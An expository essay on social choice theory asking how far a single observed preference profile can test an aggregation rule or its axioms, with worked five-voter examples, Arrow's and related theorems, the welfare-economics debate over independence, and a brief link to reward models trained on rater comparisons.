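# Can a rule for combining preferences be tested when only one set of preferences is observed?

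## Aggregation rules, preference profiles and the question of testing

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one ranking or choice, as in elections, committee decisions and comparisons of public policies. In the eighteenth century, Jean-Charles de Borda and the Marquis de Condorcet began a dispute, still unresolved, over which voting method best reflects a group's opinion. Kenneth Arrow gave the theory its modern form in 1951. Earlier writers had studied the properties of particular methods, but Arrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) describes it, started from the properties and asked which methods have them.

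Most of these properties concern what a method would do with every set of preferences the members might hold, but on any actual occasion they hold only one. It is therefore unclear how much evidence an actual decision can provide for or against the method behind it, and the answer depends a good deal on what testing a method means.

### The basic terms

A decision problem has a set of *alternatives*, such as candidates, tax rates or ways of dividing a budget. A *preference profile*, or profile for short, lists each person's ranking of the same alternatives. An *aggregation rule* is a function that assigns a group ranking or a group choice to every profile in its *domain*, the set of profiles for which it must give an answer. Theorists often let the domain contain every logically possible profile, but it can be smaller. For example, if people are dividing a pie and everyone knows beforehand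 that each person cares only about the size of his own piece, the domain can exclude profiles in which someone prefers a smaller piece.

An aggregation rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, is a function from profiles to results, not a set of instructions. Two committees that count their ballots differently still have the same rule if their counts would agree at every profile. A rule is like a table with a row for each profile, showing the group's result. If five people each rank three alternatives without ties, each has six possible rankings, so the table has 6⁵ = 7,776 rows. If every row must name a single winner, there are 3⁷⁷⁷⁶ ways to fill in the table, a number with more than 3,700 digits, and each way is a different rule. On any given day the group holds only one of these profiles, and the rest are *counterfactual profiles*.

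Theorists narrow down this enormous set by imposing *axioms*, which in this field are conditions they ask a rule to satisfy. The name can mislead, since nobody supposes that these conditions are self-evident the way axioms of logic are. Arrow called his conditions value judgments. Five axioms come up constantly.

The *Pareto condition* requires that if everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y. If a rule names only a winner, the condition requires that y not win. *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* requires that the group ranking of x and y depend only on how individuals rank x and y, so opinions of a third alternative z cannot affect it. *Anonymity* means that exchanging the rankings of two people does not change the result; a company meeting that counts votes by shareholding violates it. *Neutrality* means that if two alternatives trade places in everybody's ranking, they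 trade places in the result too. A jury rule that requires ten votes out of twelve to convict, and otherwise acquits, is not neutral, and most people think it should not be. Endriss (2024), in *Computational Social Choice 2024*, describes anonymity as symmetry between voters and neutrality as symmetry between alternatives. *Non-dictatorship* requires that there be no person whose strict preferences the group ranking follows at every profile in the domain.

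Arrow's theorem concerns rules that produce a group ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle, for every logically possible profile. If there are at least two people and at least three alternatives, no such rule satisfies all three of the Pareto condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives and non-dictatorship.

Familiar rules fail different requirements. Pairwise majority voting, which ranks x above y when more people prefer x to y than the reverse, satisfies the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship, but it does not always produce a ranking. Suppose three people have the rankings a over b over c, b over c over a, and c over a over b. One majority prefers a to b, another prefers b to c, and a third prefers c to a, so pairwise majority has no winner at this profile. Condorcet discovered this cycle. The *Borda count* gives each alternative one point for every alternative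 a person ranks below it, then sums the points over people. It always yields a ranking, but it violates independence.

### Profile P

Most of what follows uses an example in which five people rank three alternatives. In this profile, P, three people rank a over b over c, and the other two rank b over c over a. Plurality rule, which counts only first places, chooses a. So does pairwise majority, because a beats both b and c by three votes to two. An alternative that beats each of the others in pairwise votes is a *Condorcet winner*. The Borda count chooses b, which nobody ranks last.

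| Rule | What it counts | a | b | c | Choice at P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | first places | 3 | 2 | 0 | a |
| Pairwise majority | contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | a |
| Borda count | points | 6 | 7 | 2 | b |

Suppose an outsider knows the profile and learns that the group chose b. She can rule out plurality and pairwise majority, provided that the five reported their rankings honestly and nobody miscounted. She cannot infer that the group used the Borda count, because other rules that award fixed points for first, second and third place also choose b. With 10, 4 and 0 points, b wins by 32 to 30, though with 10, 3 and 0 points a wins by 30 to 29. If a last place earns nothing, b wins at P whenever a second place is worth more than a third of a first place. Borda's scheme, where it is worth half, is one of infinitely many that meet this condition. The choice of b also fits a group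 that always chooses the favourite of its fourth member, who is one of the two who rank b first, and a group whose statutes require it to choose b regardless of anyone's ranking. The outsider has read one row of the table, and a third of all the ways of filling in the table agree with that row.

If she learns instead that the group chose a, she can rule out the Borda count, but not plurality or pairwise majority. Those two rules can choose differently at other profiles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice gives a case in which 34% of voters rank x over y over z, 33% rank y over z over x, and 33% rank z over y over x. Plurality chooses x, which 66% of voters rank last, and pairwise majority chooses y. The group's choice at P gives no evidence about whether it would choose x or y in this case.

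Seeing the full group ranking at P would not help the outsider either, since plurality and pairwise majority both rank a over b over c. Each of the three people in the majority has the same ranking, so any one of them could appear to be a dictator. Aanund Hylland, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem, remarked that there need be nothing wrong with such a match, because the process may be perfectly democratic and the person may simply have been on the winning side of every issue.

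How much an observer can learn from an outcome depends on the profile. Endriss gives an example with seven voters in which a beats each rival by four votes to three, yet b wins under every scheme that awards more points for a first place than a second and more for a second than a third. An outsider who saw b chosen there could exclude pairwise majority but would learn nothing about the points, whereas at P she could at least narrow the schemes to one of two groups. At many real profiles she would learn even less, because the candidate rules agree and the result cannot separate them. Michael Regenwetter and his colleagues analysed data from a variety of elections and found that plurality, the Borda count and methods that elect the Condorcet winner often agreed perfectly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*.

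### What "testing a rule" can mean

Testing an aggregation rule can mean asking whether a group used that rule, whether the rule in use satisfies some axiom, or whether a group ought to use the rule. Evidence that helps a lot with one of these questions can be almost useless for another.

Whether a group used a given rule is a fact about its procedure. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice*, observe that people can often see the profile and the outcome but not the rule, because they cannot be sure what a different profile would have produced. The ballots and the result are enough to verify that the plurality winner won, but not that the group used plurality rule. That also requires knowing what the group would have done at every other profile, because plurality rule specifies an outcome for each one.

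Abramowitz and Mattei illustrate this with Duncan Black's rule, which picks the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Suppose a member of a group that uses Black's rule insists that it decide by the Borda count. When there is no Condorcet winner, the Borda winner wins, and an official assures the member that the group used the Borda count. This is false, because the group would have chosen a had the profile been P. If the member wanted only that the Borda winner should win that day, no harm is done. But if she cared about the procedure, the official has misled her, and she could not discover this from the ballots or the result. As a remedy, Abramowitz and Mattei mention an audit of how the group implements its rule. Someone who can read the statute or the computer code can work out the missing rows without waiting for those profiles to occur.

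One can ask whether a rule satisfies an axiom even when nobody knows which rule is in use. At P, all five people prefer b to c. If the group chose c, an outsider would know that its rule violates the Pareto condition. If it chose a or b, she would know only that the rule did not violate the condition on this occasion. Abramowitz and Mattei accordingly distinguish the demand that the outcome be Pareto-optimal from the demand that the rule be Pareto-efficient, since a group can meet the first on one occasion under a rule that fails the second.

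An outsider who has only P cannot get even that far with independence of irrelevant alternatives. Independence is an *interprofile* axiom, which links a rule's answers at two or more profiles, whereas an *intraprofile* axiom can be checked one profile at a time. The Borda count violates independence if the three people who rank a over b over c keep their ranking and the other two move c from second place to last, so that they rank b over a over c. No one has changed their mind about a and b, but a now has 8 points and b has 7, so the choice switches from b to a. Showing the violation requires the rule's answers at both profiles, and the second profile is hypothetical.

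A record of what groups have chosen does not by itself show whether a group ought to use a rule. One tradition, which Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn call proceduralist, holds that a procedure is justified by a property that follows from its definition alone. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two alternatives, majority rule is the only rule on the full domain that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and a condition that extra support for an alternative never hurts it and always breaks a tie in its favour. Anyone who accepts those conditions has a proceduralist reason to accept majority rule before anyone votes. A rival tradition treats voting as a way of finding the right answer to a question that has one, such as whether a defendant is guilty. On that view, a rule's track record could count in its favour, but only where somebody can establish the right answer by other means.

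The same difficulty arises in all three questions. A rule gives an outcome for every profile in its domain, but we observe only one profile. Arrow's framework holds the people and the alternatives fixed, so next year's election, with new candidates and a changed electorate, is a row in a different table. Strictly speaking, even majority rule among two people is a different mathematical object from majority rule among three. To count a later election as a second observation of the same rule, an observer has to assume that the group keeps the same instructions from one occasion to the next. That assumption is often sensible, but it is not part of the data.

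This difficulty also arises in practice when developers train AI systems. They collect judgements from *raters*, people who compare pairs of a system's outputs, and fit to those judgements a *reward model*, which gives each output a score that training then pushes the system to raise. Raters disagree, so a single score has to settle their disagreements somehow. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a score fitted to comparisons from many evaluators reflects an aggregation rule rather than a neutral "human preference", and that this rule comes from how the developer sampled the comparisons, modelled the labels and measured the error of the fit. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the more general claim that every objective for learning from preferences implicitly defines a collective decision rule over a model's possible behaviours.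 *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) states that, under certain conditions, scores fitted with the commonly used Bradley-Terry model rank responses exactly as the Borda count would. If five raters held profile P over three answers to a question and each compared every pair once, b would get the highest score, although three of the five prefer a. A developer who wants to know whether that is a reasonable way to treat raters has only one pool's judgements and one fitted model, and neither directly shows what scores the same training would have produced from a pool that judged differently.

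## What one observed profile can and cannot refute

Suppose the outsider trusts the ballots and the count, and assumes only that the group has some single-winner rule. Seeing b win at P cuts the 3⁷⁷⁷⁶ possible rules to 3⁷⁷⁷⁵. At any other profile, such as one in which all five people rank a first, a third of the remaining rules choose a, a third b and a third c, exactly as before. Even if she observed 7,775 of the 7,776 profiles, three rules would remain, one for each possible winner at the last profile.

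Even with only three voters and two alternatives, there are 3²⁷ possible rules, more than seven trillion, if indifference and ties are allowed (Fishburn, 1973, *The Theory of Social Choice*).

She can infer more if she assumes some axioms. Neutrality ties each profile to the five others that result from renaming the alternatives, so the winner under a neutral rule can be chosen freely at only one profile in six, and 3¹²⁹⁶ of the single-winner rules are neutral. *What's in an axiom?* (Endriss and Schmidtlein, 2025) uses this kind of count to define the strength of an axiom as the proportion of all rules that it excludes. If the rule is also anonymous, only 42 distinct patterns of opinion remain, and the number of rules drops to 3⁴², or about 10²⁰. Seeing b win at P still only divides that number by three, but it now settles the winner at 60 profiles, because P has 60 versions that differ only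 in who holds which ranking and in the names of the alternatives. She has observed the winner at one of these profiles and inferred the other 59 by assuming anonymity and neutrality, so she cannot count those 59 as evidence for either axiom.

Knowing that the rule awards points by place also helps, because the winner at P then limits how many points second place can be worth. Saari's *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* develops a geometric theory of the rankings that such rules can produce from one fixed profile, partly to design profiles on which the rules disagree.

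### Intraprofile and interprofile axioms

Without such assumptions, the outsider can still check whether the profile she saw contradicts a particular axiom. The division between intraprofile and interprofile axioms comes from Fishburn. He put conditions such as non-dictatorship, which require a certain kind of profile to exist, in a separate class he called existential. He described these classes informally and conceded that his classification of a few conditions was debatable.

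Abramowitz and Mattei call an axiom intraprofile if it can be expressed as a list of permitted pairs, each consisting of a profile and an outcome. A rule satisfies the axiom exactly when all of the rule's own pairs are on the list. For the Pareto condition, the list contains every pair in which there is no alternative that everyone prefers to the winner. An outcome is Pareto-optimal for a given profile if that one pair is on the list, whereas a rule is Pareto-efficient only if all 7,776 of its pairs are.

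Their running example, with two profiles and two outcomes, shows how an axiom can fail the definition. Four rules are possible. Suppose the axiom requires the two profiles to have different outcomes. Two rules satisfy it, and between them they use all four pairs of a profile and an outcome. The list would therefore have to contain all four pairs, but then it would also admit the two rules that give both profiles the same outcome. No list works, so the axiom is interprofile. One observation cannot refute it, because either outcome at the observed profile is allowed as long as the other profile has a different one.

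"The rule must be plurality" (with some fixed way of breaking ties) is an intraprofile axiom, because it can be stated as a list that pairs each profile with its winner. A single wrong winner therefore refutes it.

This definition is part of a larger taxonomy. Abramowitz and Mattei treat a decision as a combination of a profile, a rule and an outcome, and they classify axioms by which of these matter:

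| Class | What the axiom depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | profile | There must be a quorum. |
| Consequentialist | outcome | The winner must belong to a certain party. |
| Procedural | rule | The rule must be Pareto-efficient. |
| Blackbox | profile and outcome | The outcome must be Pareto-optimal. |
| Caudal | rule and outcome | Choose the best paper by plurality, unless mine wins, in which case any rule will do. |
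| Exigent | anything else | Use unanimity rule if Carl votes, and majority rule otherwise. |

Someone who sees the profile and the outcome can always settle structural, consequentialist and blackbox axioms. For the other classes, she generally needs to know something about the rule. Most axioms that social choice theorists discuss are procedural, and one case can test some of these much further than others.

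### The axioms one at a time

Endriss and Schmidtlein's test of an axiom uses the set of all outcomes that some rule satisfying the axiom would produce at a given profile. An outcome outside this set refutes the axiom. To show that an outcome does not refute it, it is enough to find one rule, even an unreasonable one, that satisfies the axiom and produces that outcome.

They also define an axiom's *dimensionality*, the smallest number of profiles that is always enough to expose a rule that violates it. The table below applies both ideas to P, where persons 1 to 3 rank a over b over c, and persons 4 and 5 rank b over c over a. It includes three conditions not yet introduced. *Condorcet consistency* requires that a Condorcet winner win whenever one exists. *Monotonicity* requires that a winner still win if someone moves it up in their ranking and nothing else changes. *Strategy-proofness* requires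 that nobody can ever get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking.

| Condition | Profiles needed to expose a violation | Winners at P that refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto condition | 1 | c |
| Condorcet consistency | 1 | b or c |
| Person 4 is a dictator | 1 | a or c |
| Non-dictatorship | all 7,776 | none |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 2 | none |
| Monotonicity | 2 | none |
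| Strategy-proofness | 2 | none |
| Anonymity | 2 | none |
| Neutrality | 2 | none |

Even an intraprofile axiom can be refuted only at profiles where some outcome would violate it. In Condorcet's cycle, no alternative is unanimously worse than another and there is no Condorcet winner, so no outcome there could violate the Pareto condition or Condorcet consistency. Profiles without a Condorcet winner are fairly rare in small cases. Endriss and Schmidtlein cite a calculation that about 94% of profiles for three voters and three alternatives have a Condorcet winner. But a rule may satisfy an axiom at nearly all the profiles where it could fail. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (2025) proposes comparing rules by the probability that they satisfy an axiom. For an intraprofile axiom, this probability determines how likely one randomly drawn profile is to expose a violation.

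The hypothesis that person 4 is a dictator is easy to test, because it predicts b at P. The hypothesis that someone is a dictator is harder to test. A win for a would rule out persons 4 and 5, a win for b would rule out persons 1 to 3, and only a win for c, which nobody ranks first, would rule out everyone. Non-dictatorship is the negation of this hypothesis, so one observation can prove it, but refuting it takes the entire table. Even after seeing person 1 get her first choice at 7,775 profiles, an observer could not be sure that she would get it at the last one.

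Small changes in a condition's wording can affect how many profiles are needed to expose a violation. Amartya Sen's condition of liberalism gives each person control over some pair of alternatives, such as two states of the world that differ only in the colour of that person's bedroom walls. Endriss and Schmidtlein observe that one profile is enough to expose a violation if the condition fixes in advance who controls which pair. If it requires only that each person control some pair, one may have to inspect every profile.

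The same rule, which ignores everyone's preferences, shows why P cannot refute four of the remaining axioms. Suppose a group's statutes require it to rank b over a over c whatever its members think. Exchanging two people's rankings changes nothing, so the rule is anonymous. Nobody's opinion of c affects the ranking of a and b, so it is independent. Moving b up in someone's ranking does not hurt b, so it is monotonic, and nobody can gain by lying, so it is strategy-proof. A similar rule exists for every other ranking, so no winner or ranking observed at P, or at any other single profile, can refute any of these axioms or all four together.

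That rule is not neutral, but neutral rules can produce any winner at P. "Choose person 4's first choice" gives b, "choose her second choice" gives c, and "choose her last choice" gives a. All three rules treat the alternatives alike. Neutrality therefore excludes no winner at any single profile, although it excludes a huge number of rules. Endriss and Schmidtlein calculate that with four alternatives and an odd number of voters, neutrality excludes even more rules than Condorcet consistency does. The number of rules an axiom excludes is therefore a poor guide to whether a single profile can test it.

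The outsider needs a second profile to observe a violation of these axioms directly. Let Q be the altered profile from the earlier Borda example, in which persons 4 and 5 rank b over a over c. The Borda count puts b above a at P and a above b at Q, though nobody has changed how they rank a against b. Independence forbids this combination, but it allows either order alone. A group with fixed statutes could have produced b over a at P, pairwise majority gives a over b at Q, and both rules satisfy independence. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, note that if a rule's domain contained only one profile, independence would become vacuous, since it would require only that the ranking there agree with itself.

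The same two profiles can test monotonicity. The only change from P to Q is that a moves up in two people's rankings, so a group that chose a at P and b at Q would violate it. A test of strategy-proofness compares the honest profile with the one that results when someone lies. Suppose a group uses the Borda count and breaks ties alphabetically. At P, b wins. If person 1 falsely reports a over c over b, then a and b tie with 6 points each and a wins, which is what she wanted. An outsider who saw only the honest ballots, or only the ballots that include her lie, would not know that she could gain by lying.

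### Refuting several axioms together

The outsider can, however, refute anonymity and neutrality together from one profile. Suppose three people have the rankings x over y over z, y over z over x, and z over x over y, and the group chooses x. Rename x as y, y as z, and z as x in everyone's ranking. By neutrality, y must win at the renamed profile. But the first person now ranks y over z over x, the second z over x over y, and the third x over y over z. These are the same three rankings held by different people, so by anonymity x must still win. This is a contradiction, and the same argument works if the group chooses y or z. A rule that allows ties can avoid the contradiction by declaring all three alternatives tied, and *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* (2024) notes that anonymity and neutrality force it to do so.

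So any single winner at this profile shows that the rule violates anonymity or neutrality, although no single winner at any profile refutes either axiom alone. If the alternatives are renamed, neutrality implies a different winner at the resulting profile. That profile differs from the original only in who holds which ranking, so anonymity implies that the new winner should also have won at the original, which contradicts the observation. Neutrality alone does not produce the contradiction, because renaming the alternatives changes every person's ranking. The outsider cannot tell which axiom failed, since a group that breaks ties alphabetically violates neutrality, one that defers to its chair violates anonymity, and both might have chosen x.

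Xia (2022), in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*, calls profiles like this one problematic. The conflict arises whenever some renaming of the alternatives changes the winner without changing how many people hold each ranking. The smallest case is two people who disagree about two alternatives. Xia also cites Hervé Moulin's theorem that a single-winner rule can be both anonymous and neutral if and only if the number of alternatives is not a sum of divisors of the number of people, excluding 1 as a divisor. No such rule exists for three people and three alternatives. One does exist for five people and three alternatives, and there the outsider finds no conflict at any of the 7,776 profiles. A renaming that preserved the numbers would have to group the rankings in twos or threes, with equally many people holding each ranking in a group. The number of people would then be divisible by two or three,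 which five is not.

With four people, anonymity, neutrality and the Pareto condition can together rule out any sole winner. Suppose two people rank a over b over c and the other two rank b over a over c. Exchanging the names of a and b leaves the same collection of rankings, so an anonymous and neutral rule cannot choose either a or b as the sole winner. It could choose c, but that would violate the Pareto condition because everyone ranks c last. If a rule picks a single winner here, it therefore violates at least one of the three axioms.

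May's theorem on majority rule gives another joint test. Suppose five people choose between a and b, persons 1 to 3 prefer a, and b wins. Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, proves a version of the theorem which implies that the rule cannot be anonymous, neutral and monotonic all at once. If it were neutral, a would win when persons 4 and 5 prefer a and the others prefer b. If it were also anonymous, a would win with the support of any two people, such as persons 1 and 2. If it were also monotonic, a would still win after person 3 switched to a, but this is the original profile, where b won. Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that axioms of this kind can be tested together on one profile, although testing any of them alone takes two.

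One observed profile can also refute strategy-proofness and the Pareto condition jointly, even if nobody has lied. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem covers single-winner rules on the full domain with at least three alternatives. It shows that such a rule is a dictatorship if it is strategy-proof and every alternative can win at some profile. Suppose three people rank a over b over c, two rank c over b over a, and the group chooses b as a compromise. Nobody ranks b first, so nobody is a dictator. Therefore, either someone could gain by lying at some profile, or some alternative can never win. The second possibility would violate the Pareto condition, which requires an alternative to win when everyone ranks it first, so the rule cannot satisfy both conditions.

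The outsider can learn still more if she sees the group's full ranking. Suppose that at P the group ranks b over a over c, as the Borda count does. The same three people prefer a to both b and c, and the same two disagree with them both times, yet the group puts a below b and above c. If the rule is neutral, then exchanging b and c in everyone's ranking makes the group rank c over a. But everyone's view of a against c is the same in that profile as in P, so if the rule is also independent, the group must rank c over a at P. It ranks a over c instead, so the rule cannot be both neutral and independent. Fishburn proved more generally that a neutral and independent rule must treat two pairs alike if they divide people in the same way, a requirement that theorists call single-profile neutrality.

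Arrow's theorem implies that if the rule produces a ranking at every logically possible profile and satisfies both independence and the Pareto condition, someone is a dictator. The group's ranking at P must then match that person's, but nobody at P has the observed ranking, b over a over c. The observed ranking therefore refutes independence and the Pareto condition as a pair, as well as independence and neutrality as a pair, so either independence fails or both neutrality and the Pareto condition do. An outsider with good reason to believe that the rule satisfies neutrality or the Pareto condition can conclude from one profile that it violates independence, even though independence by itself excludes no ranking at P. Knowing only that b came first would not have been enough, because the group's ranking might then have been b over c over a. A dictatorship of person 4 would produce that ranking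 and satisfy all three conditions.

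## Arguments for and against judging a rule by unobserved profiles

The Borda count violates independence because it ranks a and b differently at P and Q, but the five people in the example hold P, not Q. Soon after Arrow published his theorem, economists began to dispute whether people in that position should care about Q.

### The one-society objection

The dispute began in welfare economics, which ranks states of a society, such as distributions of goods, from better to worse. In 1938 Abram Bergson proposed doing this with a function that assigns higher numbers to better states, and Paul Samuelson developed the idea in 1947. The function was supposed to express an ethical view, which both men left open except that they usually required the function to satisfy the Pareto condition. Arrow claimed that his theorem ruled out any acceptable function of this kind.

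Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes change, we may expect a new ranking of social states, but we do not require the change in the ranking to bear any particular relation to the change in tastes. We would have "a new world and a new order" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Arrow's theorem). On this view, P and Q describe two societies that happen to have the same members. Each needs a good ranking, and neither ranking is worse for being different from the other.

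In 1954, Bergson also denied that the theorem applied to welfare economics. He rejected independence, but Fleurbaey and Mongin note that his argument relied on the concept of need and almost entirely ignored what people's preferences about third alternatives might show.

Samuelson illustrated the objection with numbers in 1967. If ties are allowed, one person can rank three alternatives in 13 ways: six without ties, three with two alternatives tied for first, three with two tied for last, and one with all three tied. Three people can hold 13³ = 2,197 different profiles. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that give a ranking for every one of these profiles, whereas Bergson, according to Samuelson, needed a ranking for only one profile, which "could be any one."

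Amartya Sen replied in 1977 that the first half of that sentence undermines the second. If Bergson's method can start from any of the 2,197 profiles, it gives a ranking for each, so it is already a rule on the full domain. Samuelson had in fact rejected any condition linking those rankings. Arrow made the same point in 1983, observing that Samuelson wanted every society to have a welfare function, so the real issue was whether the rankings of different societies should be consistent in some way.

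A smaller case shows how far such conditions restrict the choice of rule. In 1981 Samuelson listed every profile that two people can hold over three alternatives without ties, along with the group rankings that the Pareto condition allows at each. There are 36 profiles. If the group ranking cannot have ties either, the Pareto condition allows one ranking where the two people agree completely, six where they rank the alternatives in opposite orders, and two or three elsewhere. Picking an allowed ranking separately for each profile yields 6¹⁸ rules, or about a hundred trillion. All of them cover the full domain and satisfy the Pareto condition. Adding independence eliminates all but two, the dictatorships of the first and second person.

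### Who was right

Fleurbaey and Mongin call the number of profiles a red herring. They agree with the welfare economists' conclusion, because Bergson's idea does not commit him to independence, and without independence Arrow's theorem does not apply. But they think Samuelson defended that conclusion badly. He kept insisting that he needed only one profile after Sen had explained why this was irrelevant, and for decades he described independence as a plausible axiom, although it was the one he needed to reject.

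His opponents mostly got their mathematics right, including the impossibility theorems for a single fixed profile that some of them used to answer him in the 1970s, but they misunderstood Bergson's function. Economists often write it as a formula W applied to numbers that represent how well off each person is. In Bergson's version these numbers only record each person's ranking, so if the rankings change, W may have to change too. Several critics assumed that W stays the same from one profile to the next. That assumption is itself a strong interprofile condition, because it implies neutrality.

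Fleurbaey and Mongin support their verdict with a rule that uses only people's preferences, satisfies the Pareto condition and treats everyone alike. For each person, the rule takes the fraction of the whole stock of goods that she would find exactly as good as her own share. It then ranks distributions by the lowest of these fractions, and a higher one is better.

Suppose Ann and Ben share 10 loaves of bread and 10 bottles of wine. Under distribution x, Ann gets 6 loaves and 6 bottles, and Ben gets 4 of each. Under y, Ann gets 2 loaves and 7 bottles, and Ben gets 8 loaves and 3 bottles. Ben values a loaf and a bottle equally. The table shows each person's fraction, first if Ann also values them equally and then if she values a loaf as much as four bottles.

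| Ann's tastes | Ann at x | Ben at x | Ann at y | Ben at y | Better distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A loaf is worth one bottle | 60% | 40% | 45% | 55% | y |
| A loaf is worth four bottles | 60% | 40% | 30% | 55% | x |

Ann prefers x and Ben prefers y in both rows, so independence requires the same group ranking of x and y in both. The rule changes the ranking, understandably, because y gives Ann mostly wine, which is a small loss to her in the first row and a large one in the second. Her ranking of x and y does not show this difference, but her preferences about other bundles do.

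Fleurbaey (2007) later argued in *Social choice and just institutions* that Arrow reached an impossibility only by making unreasonable demands, and that fair institutions can be designed without comparing people's well-being. The bread and wine example shows that anyone who criticises a rule for how its answers at two profiles are related has to defend the particular relation they demand. It does not prove that independence is always a bad condition, since an election authority might have reasons to want it that do not apply to bread and wine.

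### Not knowing the preferences in advance

Arrow's reason for considering many profiles was that people look for a rule before they know what preferences it will have to combine. The less they know, the more profiles the rule must cover. This is a good reason for a committee that adopts a rule in January and votes in June, because the rule must give a result for any profile that might arise by then. It is also a reason to want the Pareto condition to hold for every profile.

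The argument is weaker in welfare economics. Weymark (2011), in *On Kolm's Use of Epistemic Counterfactuals in Social Choice Theory*, explains that when economists study resource allocation, each alternative is meant to describe everything relevant to the choice, including future allocations. Society would then seem to have only one choice to make, with the actual alternatives and preferences. Arrow could still appeal to uncertainty about what these are, but the economist Serge Kolm doubted that this appeal fits well with the axioms Arrow uses to relate choices in different situations.

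Ignorance about which profile will arise can justify a large domain, but independence needs some other defence. Suppose the committee knows in January that it will face either P or Q. It could decide to choose b at P and a at Q, put each decision in a sealed envelope, and open the right one in June. Not knowing which envelope it will open gives the committee a reason to put a good decision in each, but no reason to make the two decisions match.

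Arrow argued that if a candidate dies after people have submitted their rankings, we should cross out the dead candidate's name and decide from the rankings of the remaining candidates. If c dies at P and the committee applies the Borda count to the remaining candidates, a beats b by three points to two, although b would have won had c lived. It seems odd that the death of a losing candidate should change the winner.

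Fleurbaey and Mongin reply that this describes how the Borda count behaves without showing that the behaviour is unreasonable. The story also supports independence only indirectly, because it removes an alternative, whereas the axiom concerns changes in preferences over a fixed list. A committee could avoid the oddity by leaving b in place when c dies. Pearce (2021) recommends something similar in *Individual and Social Welfare*. He writes that a dead candidate is "irrelevant as a candidate, but not informationally irrelevant", because the rankings that include her may still help the group choose among the others.

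Even someone who thinks she knows the preferences can have a reason to look at other profiles, since she may be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions sensitivity analysis, which checks how much a result depends on errors in the input. Suppose a clerk misread one of the three ballots that rank a over b over c at P, and the voter really ranked b over a over c. Plurality and pairwise majority would then choose b instead of a, while the Borda count would choose b either way. A group worried about misread ballots should look at profiles like this one, but has little reason to look at profiles that differ from P on every ballot.

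### What would have happened otherwise

Kolm agreed that a group has to choose only once, for the preferences its members actually have. But he held that it must justify this choice by the choices it would have made in suitable counterfactual situations. Kolm called this the "epistemic counterfactual principle", and Weymark discusses it in an earlier version of his chapter.

The case for judging a rule by unobserved profiles is most convincing when two very different rules choose the same winner. Suppose a wins at P. Persons 4 and 5 have lost a fair vote if a won because three of the five prefer it, but they have a legitimate complaint if it won because person 1 always gets her way. The ballots and the winner are the same in both cases, so whether they have a complaint depends on what would have happened if only person 1 had preferred a. Someone who says only the actual profile matters has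 trouble explaining why persons 4 and 5 should object to one procedure and not the other.

Kolm's principle can also count against independence. Pearce reports an example that Piotr Dworczak suggested to him, based on the judgement of Solomon. Two women claim the same baby, and Solomon threatens to cut it in half. The first woman would rather see the baby go to the second than see it killed. The second would rather see it killed than go to the first. Solomon gives it to the first woman. Had their attitudes been reversed, he would have given it to the second, and this is much of what makes his judgement seem wise and not merely lucky. But each woman wants the baby for herself in both cases, so their preferences between the two possible awards are the same. Independence would require Solomon to rank the awards the same way both times. (In the Bible the threat also serves to find out what the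 women want, whereas here Solomon already knows.)

Kolm did not specify which counterfactual situations matter. Weymark proposes that, for choices meant to be impartial, the relevant situations are all those that a moral agent behind a veil of ignorance thinks might be the actual one. An agent behind the veil judges a society without knowing certain facts about it, such as which position in it is hers.

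How many profiles this includes depends on what the veil hides. Suppose the agent knows that three people rank a over b over c and two rank b over c over a, but not who they are. She then has to consider only ten profiles, one for each way of choosing the two people. Anonymity applies across these ten, so a dictatorship would violate it. The Borda count ranks b over a over c at all ten and does not violate independence on any of them. Any two of these profiles differ in how at least one person ranks a and b. Q becomes relevant only if the veil also hides how many people hold each ranking. The agent then has a reason to consider what the rule does at Q, but she still needs an argument for requiring it to rank a and b the same way there as at P.

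### Pearce's charge against positivism

Pearce thinks independence owes its appeal to bad philosophy. The logical positivists of the 1920s held that a statement is meaningful only if direct observation, perhaps with some deduction, can verify it. Samuelson wrote in 1947 that an assumption that places no restrictions on the data is meaningless, and Arrow assumed that a person's ranking describes her tastes completely. If it makes no sense to ask how strongly someone prefers b to a, then her opinion of c cannot be evidence of how strong that preference is, and nothing seems lost by ignoring c. Pearce believes that this way of thinking led Arrow to adopt independence, and that the impossibility theorem then caused much of the profession to give up on welfare economics.

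Part of Pearce's evidence is how long Samuelson took to change his mind. In 1967 Samuelson compared deciding which of Arrow's axioms to reject with deciding which triplet to put up for adoption, and he refused to give up independence. He did not write until 1987 that he and Bergson were violating it, and reasonably so. Pearce suggests that positivism explains the delay. Fleurbaey and Mongin give less philosophical reasons, among them Samuelson's dislike of the whole discussion and his habit of treating Arrow's work as a contribution to "mathematical politics", where he saw nothing wrong with the axioms.

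Positivism is in any case hard to use in defence of independence. No single profile can refute the axiom on its own, so it places no restriction on the data of a society with only one observable profile. By Samuelson's standard, it should therefore have been meaningless too.

Pearce argues against the axiom without relying on this history. He asks the reader to imagine choosing between x and y for five small children, four of whom prefer x. It then turns out that these four would get 1,001 toys under x and 1,000 under y, while the fifth has a fatal illness that will be treated only under y. Pearce would switch to y at once, although no child's ranking has changed. He cares about what each alternative would be like for each child, and a ranking is only a rough indication of that.

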